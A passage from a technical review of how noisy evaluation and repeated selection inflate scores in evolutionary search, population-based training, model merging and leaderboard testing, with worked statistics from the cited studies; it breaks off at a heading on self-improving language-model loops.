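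Qian and colleagues proved that averaging can reduce the time needed to solve OneMax and LeadingOnes from exponential to polynomial in n, the number of bits. In one case, adding or removing a single repeat makes this difference. However, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), who review such results in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, note that averaging often needs more than n³ repeats, which is a million for 100 bits. It also fails on LeadingOnes when prior noise is frequent.

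If an incumbent always gives the same answers on a fixed selection set, repeating the test gives the same score, so measuring it again requires new items. In reinforcement learning, new episodes routinely provide fresh measurements ("Population-based training and luck copied with the weights"). In a search that removes candidates by age, a design's lineage can survive only if the design is retrained.

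### Spending repeats on close contests

Measuring every candidate the same number of times wastes effort on those that are clearly good or clearly bad. Adaptive methods measure every candidate a few times, then focus on the comparisons that are still uncertain. One family of these methods, called *racing*, drops candidates as soon as the evidence shows they are worse than others.

Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, simulated the choice of a final winner in the same normal model as above. They had 8,192 measurements for between 2 and 4,096 candidates. Their best practical method measures every candidate once. It then repeatedly measures the candidate with the smallest value of

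(gap to its closest rival)² × (number of measurements so far),

where the leader's rival is the runner-up and everyone else's rival is the leader. A small value means that the candidate is close to its rival or that the program has hardly measured it.

In the reported settings, measuring every candidate the same number of times took between 1.5 and 171 times as many measurements as the adaptive method to find an equally good winner. With 128 candidates and noise twice the spread in true fitness, it took about eight times as many. The adaptive method did nearly as well as one that was given the true spread and the noise level in advance.

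The method could still have too many candidates. When the noise was eight times the spread in true fitness, it picked a worse winner from 1,024 candidates than from 512. It measures every candidate at least once, and in this case discarding half of them unmeasured would have given a better winner.

*LUCIE*, by Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues (2022), applies a similar idea in every generation. It keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's average score and splits the population into candidates it would currently keep and candidates it would drop. It then measures again the candidate in the first group whose interval reaches lowest and the candidate in the second group whose interval reaches highest. It repeats this until the two intervals overlap by less than a set tolerance or the generation's budget runs out. Survivors keep their earlier measurements, so their intervals tend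 to narrow over time.

Lecarpentier and colleagues compared LUCIE with an ordinary evolutionary search and with one that measured each candidate ten times. On the ten-bit versions of OneMax and LeadingOnes, the ordinary search was fastest without noise and the search that measured ten times was slowest. When they added random errors as large as the maximum score, the ordinary search made no progress and LUCIE performed best.

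They found a similar pattern when evolving small neural networks for three control tasks. With little noise, LUCIE and measuring each candidate ten times both did worse than the ordinary search on two tasks, and all three methods reached the top score on the third. With more noise, LUCIE did best, even with errors of up to eight times the maximum score. Few machine learning scores are that noisy, so the low-noise results may be the better guide for many searches. LUCIE's advantage is that a researcher doesn't have to know in advance how much noise to expect.

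### Populations as protection

A larger population can partly replace repeated measurement because it spreads the influence of luck over more candidates. Kruisselbrink calls repeated measurement *explicit averaging* and the use of a larger population *implicit averaging*.

Antipov and colleagues analyzed a search on OneMax that produces λ children per generation from one parent. They proved that if λ is at least a constant times ln n, the running time stays on the order of n log n even when noise affects a constant share of measurements. The same holds if the search always discards the parent.

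Much of this protection comes from exact copies of the parent. As in comma selection, about 37% of children are such copies, and the program measures each one separately. The search generally loses its current best string only if noise spoils the scores of the parent and all its copies. If noise affects half of all measurements, the chance that it hits all of them is about 41% with one child but less than 1% with twenty. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* uses this argument but adds that more children also mean more chances for a bad child to get a lucky score.

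Antipov and colleagues had the search measure the parent again in each generation. Antipov and Doerr's later work on LeadingOnes does not settle whether remeasuring is necessary for OneMax or for larger populations.

Keeping many parents is less reliable. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), a larger parent population helps in a case where the chance of losing the best candidate falls exponentially with population size. In another case, the chance falls only in proportion to population size, and the search still takes exponential time. Qian and colleagues also describe a case with additive noise where averaging works and a large parent population does not. For a problem with n bits, the noise in that case has a standard deviation of at least n^1.5. With 100 bits, that is at least 1,000, on a problem with a maximum score of 100. Most machine learning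 searches face far less noise.

A large population also has a drawback. In Kruisselbrink's experiments, producing more children per generation slowed the search, though it ended closer to the target.

### Confidence from ancestors

Evolution may also repeat measurements without anyone planning it. evolution.ml's *How Confidence in Performance Accumulates Over Evolution* argues that we can be more confident in later candidates than their single scores alone would justify, because the search has already tested their parts in many ancestors.

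Averaging the scores of close relatives gives a reliable estimate of their quality if their true quality is similar and the noise in their scores is independent. Suppose 25 close relatives all have a true accuracy of about 72%, and the search scores each on a different set of 100 items. Their average score has a standard error of only 0.9 points. But an ordinary search doesn't calculate this average. It selects and reports the highest of the 25 scores, which will be about 81%.

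The website's demonstration does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates a candidate's quality from its own score and those of similar candidates. During a search on one numerical problem, the model's estimate for the best candidate became more accurate and its confidence interval narrowed, which shows that the scores of similar candidates can improve an estimate. Because the model was used only to analyse the results, the demonstration does not show that the candidate's own score became less inflated or that the search chose better candidates.

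The noise must also be independent for each relative. If the search scores all 25 on the same 100 items, their scores share most of the error that comes from the choice of items, and a long line of successful ancestors may only mean that the family suits those items.

Averaging the scores of a candidate's direct ancestors is also not enough, because the search chose them for their high scores. The estimate has to include the relatives that the search discarded, as the website's model did by using every candidate. Even then, a part that worked well in earlier candidates may work badly in a new combination, so the relatives' scores are less relevant after a large mutation.

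## Population-based training and luck copied with the weights

In population-based training, a copy inherits its parent's trained weights as well as its settings, unlike a child in architecture search. The settings can then get credit for luck in training, so the method can produce an excellent network but mislead researchers about how to train another.

### The method step by step

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method mainly in reinforcement learning, where a network called an *agent* learns by trial and error to earn reward, for example in a game. They trained 10 to 80 agents at once, each with its own random weights and settings. Every agent goes through the same cycle:

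1. It trains for 1 to 10 million game steps.
2. The program scores it by its mean reward over the last ten training episodes.
3. If another agent is doing better, the program may replace the weaker agent's weights and settings with the stronger one's.
4. After a copy, the program multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or sometimes draws a new value, and training continues.

At the end, the program returns the weights with the highest score. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games, the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance. Random search, which trains the same number of agents with no copying and with settings that are chosen at random and stay fixed, reached 93%.

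### Deciding when to copy

Jaderberg and colleagues used two main rules for step 3. Under truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random agent from the top 20%. This replaces a fifth of the agents each time, even if their scores differ only because of noise.

The other rule uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large compared with the variation within each group. The program picks another agent at random and copies it only if its mean reward over the last ten episodes is higher and the difference passes the test. At the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least about 0.94 times the standard deviation of a single episode's reward. If two agents are equally good, the program copies in about 2.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% if it always copied the higher scorer. But the test also misses about 80% of real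 differences of half a standard deviation.

Later systems used more episodes to compare agents before copying. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a t-test over 3,000 episodes per agent, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. In *IMPALA* (2018), an agent copies another only after 5,000 episode rewards, and only if the other's score is more than 5 percentage points higher.

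*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains language models on problems with automatically checkable answers. Because validation scores are noisy, the method replaces a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than both the population's standard deviation and 5% of the best score. If the gap is smaller, the method may change the model's settings but doesn't replace it.

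Noise can still trigger replacements under this rule. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, the validation score comes from two answers to each of 229 puzzles. At 80% accuracy, the noise from sampling answers has a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. If it were 1.4 points, the worst of eight equally good models would trail the best by about 4 points on average, which is 5% of 80. The program can also copy earlier saved models if their recorded scores match or beat the current best. It doesn't measure them again, so it can keep copying a model because of one lucky score.

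### Which luck a copy keeps

Copied weights keep the benefit of lucky training but not of a lucky evaluation, and copied settings keep neither. The normal model from earlier sections shows how much of the winner's lead survives in each case. Let the settings contribute a variance of a² to the scores, training luck b² and evaluation noise e², all independent. Copying the winner's weights preserves this share of its lead:

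(a² + b²) / (a² + b² + e²).

Using only the winner's settings to train a new network preserves a smaller share:

a² / (a² + b² + e²).

Both are heritabilities, one for the copied weights and the other for the settings. For example, let a² = 1, b² = 2 and e² = 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 32 agents then appears to be 4.1 points better than average. Its copied weights are actually 3.1 points better, but a new network trained with its settings would be only 1.0 point better.

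More evaluation episodes can remove the noise, but the settings would still get too much credit. Even with perfect measurement, the settings in this example would account for only a third of the winner's lead.

When the program scores every network on the same fixed items, a copy also inherits the error in its parent's score that comes from the choice of items. Jaderberg and colleagues tuned translation models on one set of texts and tested them on another. The models beat a hand-tuned baseline by 0.52 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on the selection set and by 0.35 on the test set. The 0.17-point difference is consistent with the selection set overstating the gain, though the same improvement may also raise BLEU by different amounts on the two sets.

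A copy caused by a lucky evaluation also overwrites another agent's weights. If the two agents were equally good, average quality doesn't fall, but the population loses a separate line of development. In the two experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees, all final agents descended from a single initial agent. That alone doesn't show that this agent was better than the rest, because lines that die out are never replaced, and a single line would eventually remain even if every score were pure noise.

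### Falling behind random search

Population-based training can also fail when its scores are accurate. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated robots. They repeated each experiment with seven random seeds and scored every agent on 512 episodes. In ordinary population-based training, copies of the top quarter replaced the bottom quarter every million steps.

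The table gives their results for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, averaged over the middle half of the seven runs.

| Method | Reward after 50 million steps | Reward after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with default settings | 2,881 | 4,261 |
| Random search | 3,309 | 7,005 |
| Ordinary population-based training | 3,822 | 3,870 |
| Multi-frequency version | 3,852 | 9,545 |

Ordinary population-based training had an early lead over random search but hardly improved afterwards. After a billion steps, it was behind random search on four of the five main tasks.

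Except for the single agent's, each result is the highest of 32 measured scores, and the winner was not measured again. Some inflation is therefore certain, but it is small. Averaging 512 episodes reduces the noise to about 4.4% of the standard deviation between episodes, so the best of 32 equally good agents would be overrated by about 9% of that standard deviation. Inflation could explain the 3,135-point gap between random search and ordinary population-based training only if single-episode scores had a standard deviation of about 34,000 and only random search were affected.

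Taking the best of 32 also favors variety, and this part of random search's advantage is real. Random search has 32 separate chances of a good training run, far more than a population of near-copies has. Someone who can do only one run shouldn't expect the best-of-32 result.

Doulazmi and colleagues give two explanations for the failure, neither of which requires noisy scores. One is that population-based training selects settings greedily, for their short-term effect on the score. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score immediately because the agent settles into the solution it has already found. Frequent selection therefore favours low learning rates, which make it harder to find a better solution later. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, had already described this problem and noted that good hand-tuned schedules often keep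 the learning rate high for much of training.

Choosing new settings with a statistical model instead of random changes doesn't necessarily help. In theory, the results of population-based training that does this approach those of the greedy schedule, not the best one (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025, *To be greedy, or not to be*).

The other explanation is loss of diversity. Repeated copying fills the population with descendants of a few agents, and these descendants may all be stuck with the same mediocre solution, such as running on one leg.

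The multi-frequency version splits the 32 agents into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If an agent from a slower group does better than one in a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its settings. If an agent from a faster group does better, the slower group copies only its weights and combines them with the settings of the slower group's own best agent. The slower group thus gains the faster group's skill without adopting settings that may not be good in the long run. Copying settings in both directions gave worse results.

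Using a single slower frequency also helped. Most slower versions of ordinary population-based training beat random search, although the best interval differed between tasks. These versions also scored agents on 512 episodes, so more accurate measurement doesn't explain the improvement.

### Copying weights without changing settings

To isolate training luck, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same default settings and copied only weights. They compared these agents with 32 that trained independently with the same settings. Because there was also little evaluation noise, selection could act on little besides training luck.

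On Walker2D and another task, HalfCheetah, ordinary copying beat the independent agents, which is good evidence that training luck can be worth copying. Performance dropped when the program also tuned the settings on these tasks, so short-sighted tuning probably contributed to the poor Walker2D result above. Copying weights alone could also do worse than independent training, which Doulazmi and colleagues attribute to lost diversity. The multi-frequency version improved performance significantly even with fixed settings.

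Jaderberg and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels. Copying only weights beat random search on two levels and lost on the other two. Copying both weights and settings beat random search on all four.

Xu and colleagues separated the two effects in language models. They compared eight models trained independently with eight that could copy one another, with and without changes to the settings. The table gives accuracy on held-out Enigmata puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "best model" is the one with the highest average validation score.

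| Method | Good initial settings: average | Good initial settings: best model | Poor initial settings: average | Poor initial settings: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying, settings fixed | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying, settings changed | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With good initial settings, copying raised the average by more than 2 points but left the best model about as good as before. It brought the other models up to the level of the luckiest run. A developer who needs only one model would have done almost as well by training eight models independently and using the validation set to choose one.

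With poor initial settings, the independent models improved at first and then deteriorated. Copying prevented most of this loss even without better settings, perhaps because models could return to weights saved before the decline. Changing the settings added another 6 points. Each row describes only one group of eight models, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

### Rerunning a discovered schedule

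Because settings change during training, the winner's ancestry gives a *schedule*, a list of the settings used at each stage. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) suggests using a larger population to find an efficient schedule if a developer expects to train the model again.

But the original run never tests the whole schedule on a new network. At each stage, the program tries settings on weights that survived earlier rounds of selection. A schedule may seem good because its network was repeatedly lucky, or because the schedule suits the unusual weights that luck produced. Only new training runs with different seeds can show what the schedule achieves on average.

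Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) carried out this test in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. They ran their version of population-based training eight times per task, took the best schedule from each run and used it to train new networks from scratch.

| Task | Original result | New networks, same schedules |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.0% | 73.4% |
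| Fashion-MNIST | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Humanoid robot control | 9,272 | 6,939 |

The schedules worked just as well on new networks in the three image tasks. On Humanoid, the average reward fell by 25% and results varied much more. The middle half of the results was between 8,831 and 9,737 originally, and between 4,372 and 8,887 for the new networks.

This drop may also have causes other than losing the copied weights. Chebykin and colleagues also tested ASHA, a search method that stops poor runs early but never copies weights between runs. Its reward on Humanoid also fell by 25%, from 8,241 to 6,197, when they reused its best settings. Both methods had selected the best of several training runs, while a single new run gets no benefit from selection.

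The original agents did perform that well, so the higher figure correctly describes their weights, but the lower figure better predicts the result of reusing the schedule. Chebykin and colleagues suggest treating population-based training in unstable settings such as reinforcement learning as a way to train weights rather than to find hyperparameters.

In a simpler test of transfer, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of their eight models into one fixed configuration, mostly by taking medians, and trained eight new models with it. On Nemotron, a mixture of maths, programming and other tasks, the new models beat the original baseline but did worse than the population. Some of the improvement therefore came from better settings. The rest may have come from copying weights or from changing settings during training, but this test can't separate the two.

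### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Methods that search for one fixed configuration have the same problem when they choose it by its results on a few random seeds. Each seed used for tuning works like an item in a selection set. Some settings happen to suit that seed, and rerunning them with the same seed would mostly repeat the luck.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much worse results were on new seeds. They compared random search with DEHB, an evolutionary method that gives promising settings longer training runs, and PB2, a variant of population-based training. The table shows the results of tuning on one seed for two simple control tasks. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better.

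| Method | Acrobot, tuning seed | Acrobot, test seeds | Pendulum, tuning seed | Pendulum, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 70.6 | 341.3 | 111.5 | 150.5 |
| PB2 | 305.3 | 353.7 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| Random search | 77.8 | 136.8 | 88.6 | 168.3 |

On Pendulum, PB2 had the best result on its tuning seed and by far the worst on new seeds. On Acrobot, DEHB was slightly better than random search on its tuning seed but much worse on new seeds. A paper that reported tuning-seed results for its own method and test-seed results for the other methods could therefore identify the wrong method as best. The averages are also uncertain, since PB2's 840.7 has a standard deviation of 580 across tuning runs.

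Tuning on more seeds helped only in some cases. With three seeds, PB2's penalty on new Pendulum seeds fell to 171.0, but with five it was 661.3. On Acrobot, DEHB's penalty on new seeds rose from 341.3 with one tuning seed to about 465 with five or ten. Eimer and colleagues suggest that tuning on many seeds makes the search harder. They recommend tuning on several seeds and reporting results on separate ones.

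The earlier paper *Quantity vs. Quality* (Hertel, Baldi and Gillen, 2020) also found little benefit from repeated runs during tuning. It tuned PPO2, a version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a budget of 100 training runs, then trained the chosen configuration 20 more times to estimate its true quality. On a pole-balancing task, random search reached an average reward of 139.1 with one run per configuration, 123.0 with three and 105.7 with five.

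On a pendulum task, the results were −449.3, −490.2 and −444.6, so five runs per configuration did slightly better than one. The best method on both tasks was a form of Bayesian optimisation that models the noise and shares information between similar configurations. This agrees with the earlier finding that trying more candidates often works better than repeating measurements, provided someone reruns the final choice.

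Newer evidence suggests that seeds matter most when choosing between good configurations. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of combinations of algorithm and dataset. But the best configurations scored much closer together, so luck can more easily decide which ranks first.

Confirming a small improvement can take many new runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds in reinforcement learning for language models. By its calculation, a comparison needs 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain reliably and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

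Results from only a few seeds can also look more stable than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

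## Choosing among many merged checkpoints

Model merging needs no training, so a search can score thousands of candidates. The highest-scoring candidate may then be the luckiest one, and nearly all of its luck is item error, meaning error from the choice of test items.

### Mixing weights and stacking layers

The simplest merge is an average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models with the same design, the merged model has the weights

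θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This usually works only if both models come from the same base model and further training has not moved them too far from it.

With several models, researchers often add up the changes that training made to the base model:

θ = θ_base + Σ λₖ(θₖ − θ_base).

The λₖ are the *mixing coefficients*, and they need not sum to 1. Two common refinements, TIES and DARE, reduce conflicts between the models. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where models change a weight in opposite directions, averages only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE sets a random share p of each model's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average change the same.

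*Layer recombination* keeps the weights fixed and changes which layers process the text, and in what order. A token might pass through the early layers of model A, then some layers of model B, then layers of A again. Layers may then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the search may also have to rescale the values passed between them.

An evolutionary search treats the coefficients, or the list of layers, as the candidate, and scores the merged model that they produce.

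### A search over 1,000 merges

Akiba and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English maths models, all trained further from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

Akiba and colleagues' main search set only six numbers: a mixing coefficient and the share of changes to keep for each of three source models. They used CMA-ES, which draws nine candidates per generation for a problem of this size. The search ran for 1,000 trials and scored each merge on all 1,069 selection problems. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The merge with the highest selection score became the final model, which they tested on 250 separate problems.

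| Model | Accuracy on the 250 test problems |
|---|---|
| Best source model | 30.0% |
| Merge with ready-made settings (DARE and TIES) | 35.2% |
| Best source model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved mixing coefficients | 52.0% |
| Evolved layer recombination | 36.4% |
| Both | 55.2% |

A score near 50% on 250 problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the gain of almost 17 points over the ready-made settings is far too large to be luck. Selection used the other 1,069 problems, so it cannot have inflated this gain. The further 3.2 points from adding layer recombination are much weaker evidence because they amount to eight problems.

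The layer search also made some use of the test problems. It had 192 slots, each of which could include or skip a particular layer, and it scored 12,800 candidates on batches of 200 problems. Akiba and colleagues set aside another 200 problems to choose which stage of the search to keep. But they ran the search for every combination and order of source models and reported the best scores, apparently chosen by test accuracy. If the six ordered pairs of the three models were equally good and had independent errors, the best test score would be about 4 points too high. That is a large part of the 6.4-point gain over the best source model, though the true inflation is probably smaller because the order made a real difference.

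Akiba and colleagues also tried giving different groups of layers their own coefficients. This brought no notable improvement, which they attributed to the limited selection data.

### Why running the same test again fails

The merged models in this study used *greedy decoding*, which always outputs the most likely next word. Rerunning the winner ten times would therefore produce nearly identical scores. A researcher might take this as evidence of accuracy, but every run would contain the same item error.

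Rebuilding a DARE merge with a new random choice of which weight changes to drop produces a different model. This shows whether the recipe works reliably, but the evaluation problems stay the same, so a recipe that happens to suit them keeps its advantage. If the merged weights will be released without rebuilding, the effect of the random choice isn't noise, because it is part of the released model.

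Only new items help, either in a larger selection set or in a final held-out test.

Merged candidates are near-copies of one another, which lowers their effective number and limits the inflation. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) provides an extreme example. Its baseline mixes two small digit classifiers using every coefficient from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.00001. This produces 100,001 candidates, but neighbouring candidates have almost the same weights and will label almost every image identically. The highest score is therefore much less inflated than it would be with 100,001 unrelated classifiers.

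### How inflated a merge's score could be

None of the merging studies in this section measures the winner's curse directly. They report held-out scores for their final models but not the matching selection scores needed to calculate the inflation. The normal model can still give a rough range for that inflation.

The table shows the winner's expected inflation, in percentage points, when all candidates have a true accuracy of 40%, first for independent candidates and then for near-copies that behave like ten independent ones. Ten is an assumption, since nobody has measured the effective number for these merges.

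| Selection items | Candidates | Inflation if independent | Inflation if the effective number is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 175 | 30 | 17 |
| 50 | 175 | 19 | 11 |
| 100 | 175 | 13 | 8 |
| 1,069 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |

The last row matches the size of Akiba and colleagues' main search, where the selection score was probably no more than a few points too high. The other rows use set sizes from a method, described below, that needs less computation. Real differences between candidates would lower all these figures. Those differences are large early in a search, but later candidates tend to be similar in quality and give similar answers.

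Even with an effective number of ten checkpoints, keeping the inflation below one point would take about 5,700 selection items. Testing the winner separately avoids the inflation with far fewer items.

### Scoring merges on 20 questions

Scoring a merged model on maths problems takes much more compute than creating it. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that scoring 1,000 merges on 1,000 problems each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. Their method scores each merge on only 20 to 100 problems and uses a statistical model to estimate its accuracy on the rest.

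The statistical model comes from *item response theory*, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different exam questions. The probability that model m answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ)),

where γₘ is a list of the model's abilities, αᵢ describes which abilities the question requires, and βᵢ is its difficulty. The method works as follows:

1. It estimates αᵢ and βᵢ from the public results of many other models.
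2. The source models answer the full set of questions once, which gives their abilities.
3. The method assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its sources' abilities. A few answers from the merge are then enough to estimate the weights.
4. It predicts the merge's answers to all the questions it has not been asked.

In the default version, the fitness score averages the observed accuracy on the small sample with an estimate that relies mostly on the predictions. If a merge gets two extra questions out of 20 right by luck, its observed accuracy rises by 10 points and its fitness score by about 5. The lucky answers also affect the estimated weights, so the predictions may rise as well.

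*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports a test of the estimator on six existing merges. The average absolute error was 5.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 3.1 to 5.6 points on four other benchmarks. None of the six merges was the winner of a search that used the estimator, so the test measures the error before selection, not the error in the highest of 175 estimates.

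If the errors are normal and centred on zero, an average absolute error of 5.7 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.1. The highest-scoring of 175 equally good merges would then be overrated by about 19 points if their errors were independent, and by about 11 if the errors were correlated enough to act like ten independent ones.

Mencattini and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee against the winner's curse, but its proof gets an inequality backwards. They treat the score as an error to minimise. Their theorem states that if each candidate's estimate is off by at most ε on average, the lowest estimate is on average within ε of the lowest true error. The proof assumes that the average of the minimum is at least as large as the minimum of the averages, when in fact it is never larger. Three equally good candidates are enough for a counterexample. If their estimates have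 independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, each is off by 0.80 on average, but the winner's curse puts the lowest 0.85 below the true error on average. With 175 candidates, that gap grows to 2.70.

The method's held-out results are more informative. For Japanese maths, each search scored 175 merges, and Mencattini and colleagues tested the winner on questions outside the small sample.

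| Selection questions | Merges scored | Time on one graphics card | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 175 | 10 h 15 min | 34% |
| 30 | 175 | 10 h 30 min | 38% |
| 50 | 175 | 12 h 20 min | 38% |
| 100 | 175 | 21 h | 42% |
| 1,000 (Akiba and colleagues' model) | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |

Using five times as many questions raised accuracy by 8 points and only doubled the search time, because building each merge also takes time. The gain fits the theory that less item error leads to better choices, but it would take repeated searches to show how much of it is luck.

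The 7-point gap to the last row has several possible causes. Akiba and colleagues' search used more questions, but it also scored more merges and used a different second maths model. Its 49% may also be slightly too high, because Akiba and colleagues selected their model on about four fifths of the GSM8K test problems, and Mencattini and colleagues drew their test from a new translation of the same problems.

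The other test scores aren't strictly held out either, because the source models' answers to the test questions helped set the estimator. However, the search never used a merged model's answers to those questions.

Selection on 20 questions can still find real improvements. In another experiment, a search that used 20 questions in each of four languages produced a model that beat the separate models for those languages by 4 to 19 points on questions not used in the search. Mencattini and colleagues also merged an Italian model with itself, and its accuracy fell, which suggests that the gains came from combining different models rather than from fitting the style of the selection questions.

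### Held-out scores in later studies

M2N2 cuts two models at a random point, mixes the parts before and after the cut in different proportions, and adds the result to an archive if it beats the worst member. Abrantes and colleagues used this method to combine a maths model with one trained to shop on a simulated website. The search made 1,000 evaluations on 1,319 GSM8K training problems and 100 shopping tasks. The test sets were the same sizes and did not overlap with the search data. Over three runs, M2N2 averaged 63.5 across the two tests, compared with 60.1 for an ordinary genetic algorithm.

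The genetic algorithm scored 87.91 on the shopping tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the three runs. All three runs used the same 100 test tasks, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of tasks. A different hundred tasks could easily change the score by 3 points.

M2N2's way of keeping the archive diverse may increase item error. Each question has a fixed amount of fitness, which is split among the models that answer it correctly. In an archive of 15, a model gets 15 times as much fitness from a question that only it gets right as from one that every model gets right. This protects rare skills, but it also heavily rewards rare lucky answers. Abrantes and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately, but their test results suggest that the benefit outweighs the harm.

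*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws new selection items during the search. Each draw takes 1,319 items from GSM8K's training set and 200 from a multilingual benchmark. A merge that suits one draw has no special advantage on the next, so item error becomes more like evaluation noise. But as with reshuffled data splits, candidates no longer share the same easy and hard questions. If the search keeps old scores, a merge that had an easy draw can also stay in the population too long.

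Zhang and colleagues report results on separate test items. With default settings, their method scored 78.2% on GSM8K and the main competing method 78.0%. The standard error of each score is about 1.1 points, so this comparison does not show which method is better.

Both studies select on GSM8K training problems, which the source models may already have seen. Akiba and colleagues first tried the same training set and found that it gave inaccurate scores because the maths models had already trained on it. A merge may score well on such problems because it preserves memorised answers. Drawing more problems from the same set would repeat this error, so selection problems must be new to the source models as well as to the search.

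### Checkpoints and ensembles

Developers face the same choice without merging anything. During ordinary training, a program may save a checkpoint after every pass through the data and keep the one with the best validation score. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, count these comparisons. If a developer trains N networks and checks each one q times, the final choice is the best of N × q scores. When the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation s, the best validation loss will on average be too good by at most

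s√(2 ln(Nq)).

For 20 networks with 50 checks each, this upper limit is 3.7s. For 1,000 independent, equally good candidates, the exact bias would be 3.2s. But checkpoints from one run are similar, and if all 50 from each run had the same validation error, the bias would be only 1.9s, the same as for 20 independent candidates. Pintelas and Livieris's derivation gives only an upper limit, although they write that the bias grows "at least" as fast as their formula.

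Combining several networks into an *ensemble*, which averages their predictions, can add to the bias. A common method starts with one network and repeatedly adds whichever network most improves the validation score. Each addition is another choice based on the same data, so the ensemble can overfit the validation set even if every member seems reasonable.

Pintelas and Livieris propose using the validation set less. Their program trains each network for one to three passes without choosing among checkpoints. It then averages the weights of random pairs, adds a little noise, trains the results briefly, and picks some at random for a pool. Selection on validation data starts only after this. The program groups networks that make similar predictions, averages the weights of several networks in each group, and uses the validation set to decide how much each average counts in the final ensemble.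 This reduces but does not eliminate comparisons, so the ensemble's validation score may still be inflated.

Pintelas and Livieris's main test doesn't isolate the winner's curse. They deliberately split the images so that the test set differs from the training and validation sets, then measure the drop from validation to test score. Even a network that nobody had selected could score lower on the test set, because its images are of a different kind. Random splits better separate the effect of selection from the effect of different images. Pintelas and Livieris treat random splits as low-risk, but selection inflates the winner's score there too.

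### Private variants on public leaderboards

A public leaderboard can also become a selection set. The Automerger project picks two models at random from the top 20 of a public leaderboard and merges them. If the merged model scores well, it joins the leaderboard and can become a parent in later merges. Akiba and colleagues, who describe the project, predicted that these merges would overfit the leaderboard's benchmarks.

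Companies can make a similar selection in private. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. In their simulations, the best expected rating rose with the number of variants tested. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

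The Arena's operators replied that they publish ratings only for models that companies release, so a company cannot simply report its highest private score. They also objected to the simulation, arguing that the best of several different models really is better than the average one.

Both sides are partly right, because the best variant's lead is partly real and partly luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each private rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would remove this inflation if the operators discarded the votes from private testing. If they kept those votes and they made up a quarter of the total, about 5 points of inflation would remain. A real improvement would survive in either case, but companies that can test many variants would still have an advantage over those that can test only one.

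## Repeated selection on one validation set in self-improving language-model systems

A language model can generate the mutations in an evolutionary search. It reads a prompt, a program or an agent's instructions, usually with some examples of failures, and writes a new version. If the new version scores better on a set of test items, the system keeps it and starts the next round from it. Developers call such systems *self-improving*, especially when the model that rewrites the instructions also does the tasks.

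These loops are very vulnerable to item error because the selection set may have only a few dozen items, and the loop uses the same ones for every comparison. An incumbent that happens to suit those items therefore keeps its advantage for the rest of the run.

### Instructions that a model rewrites for itself

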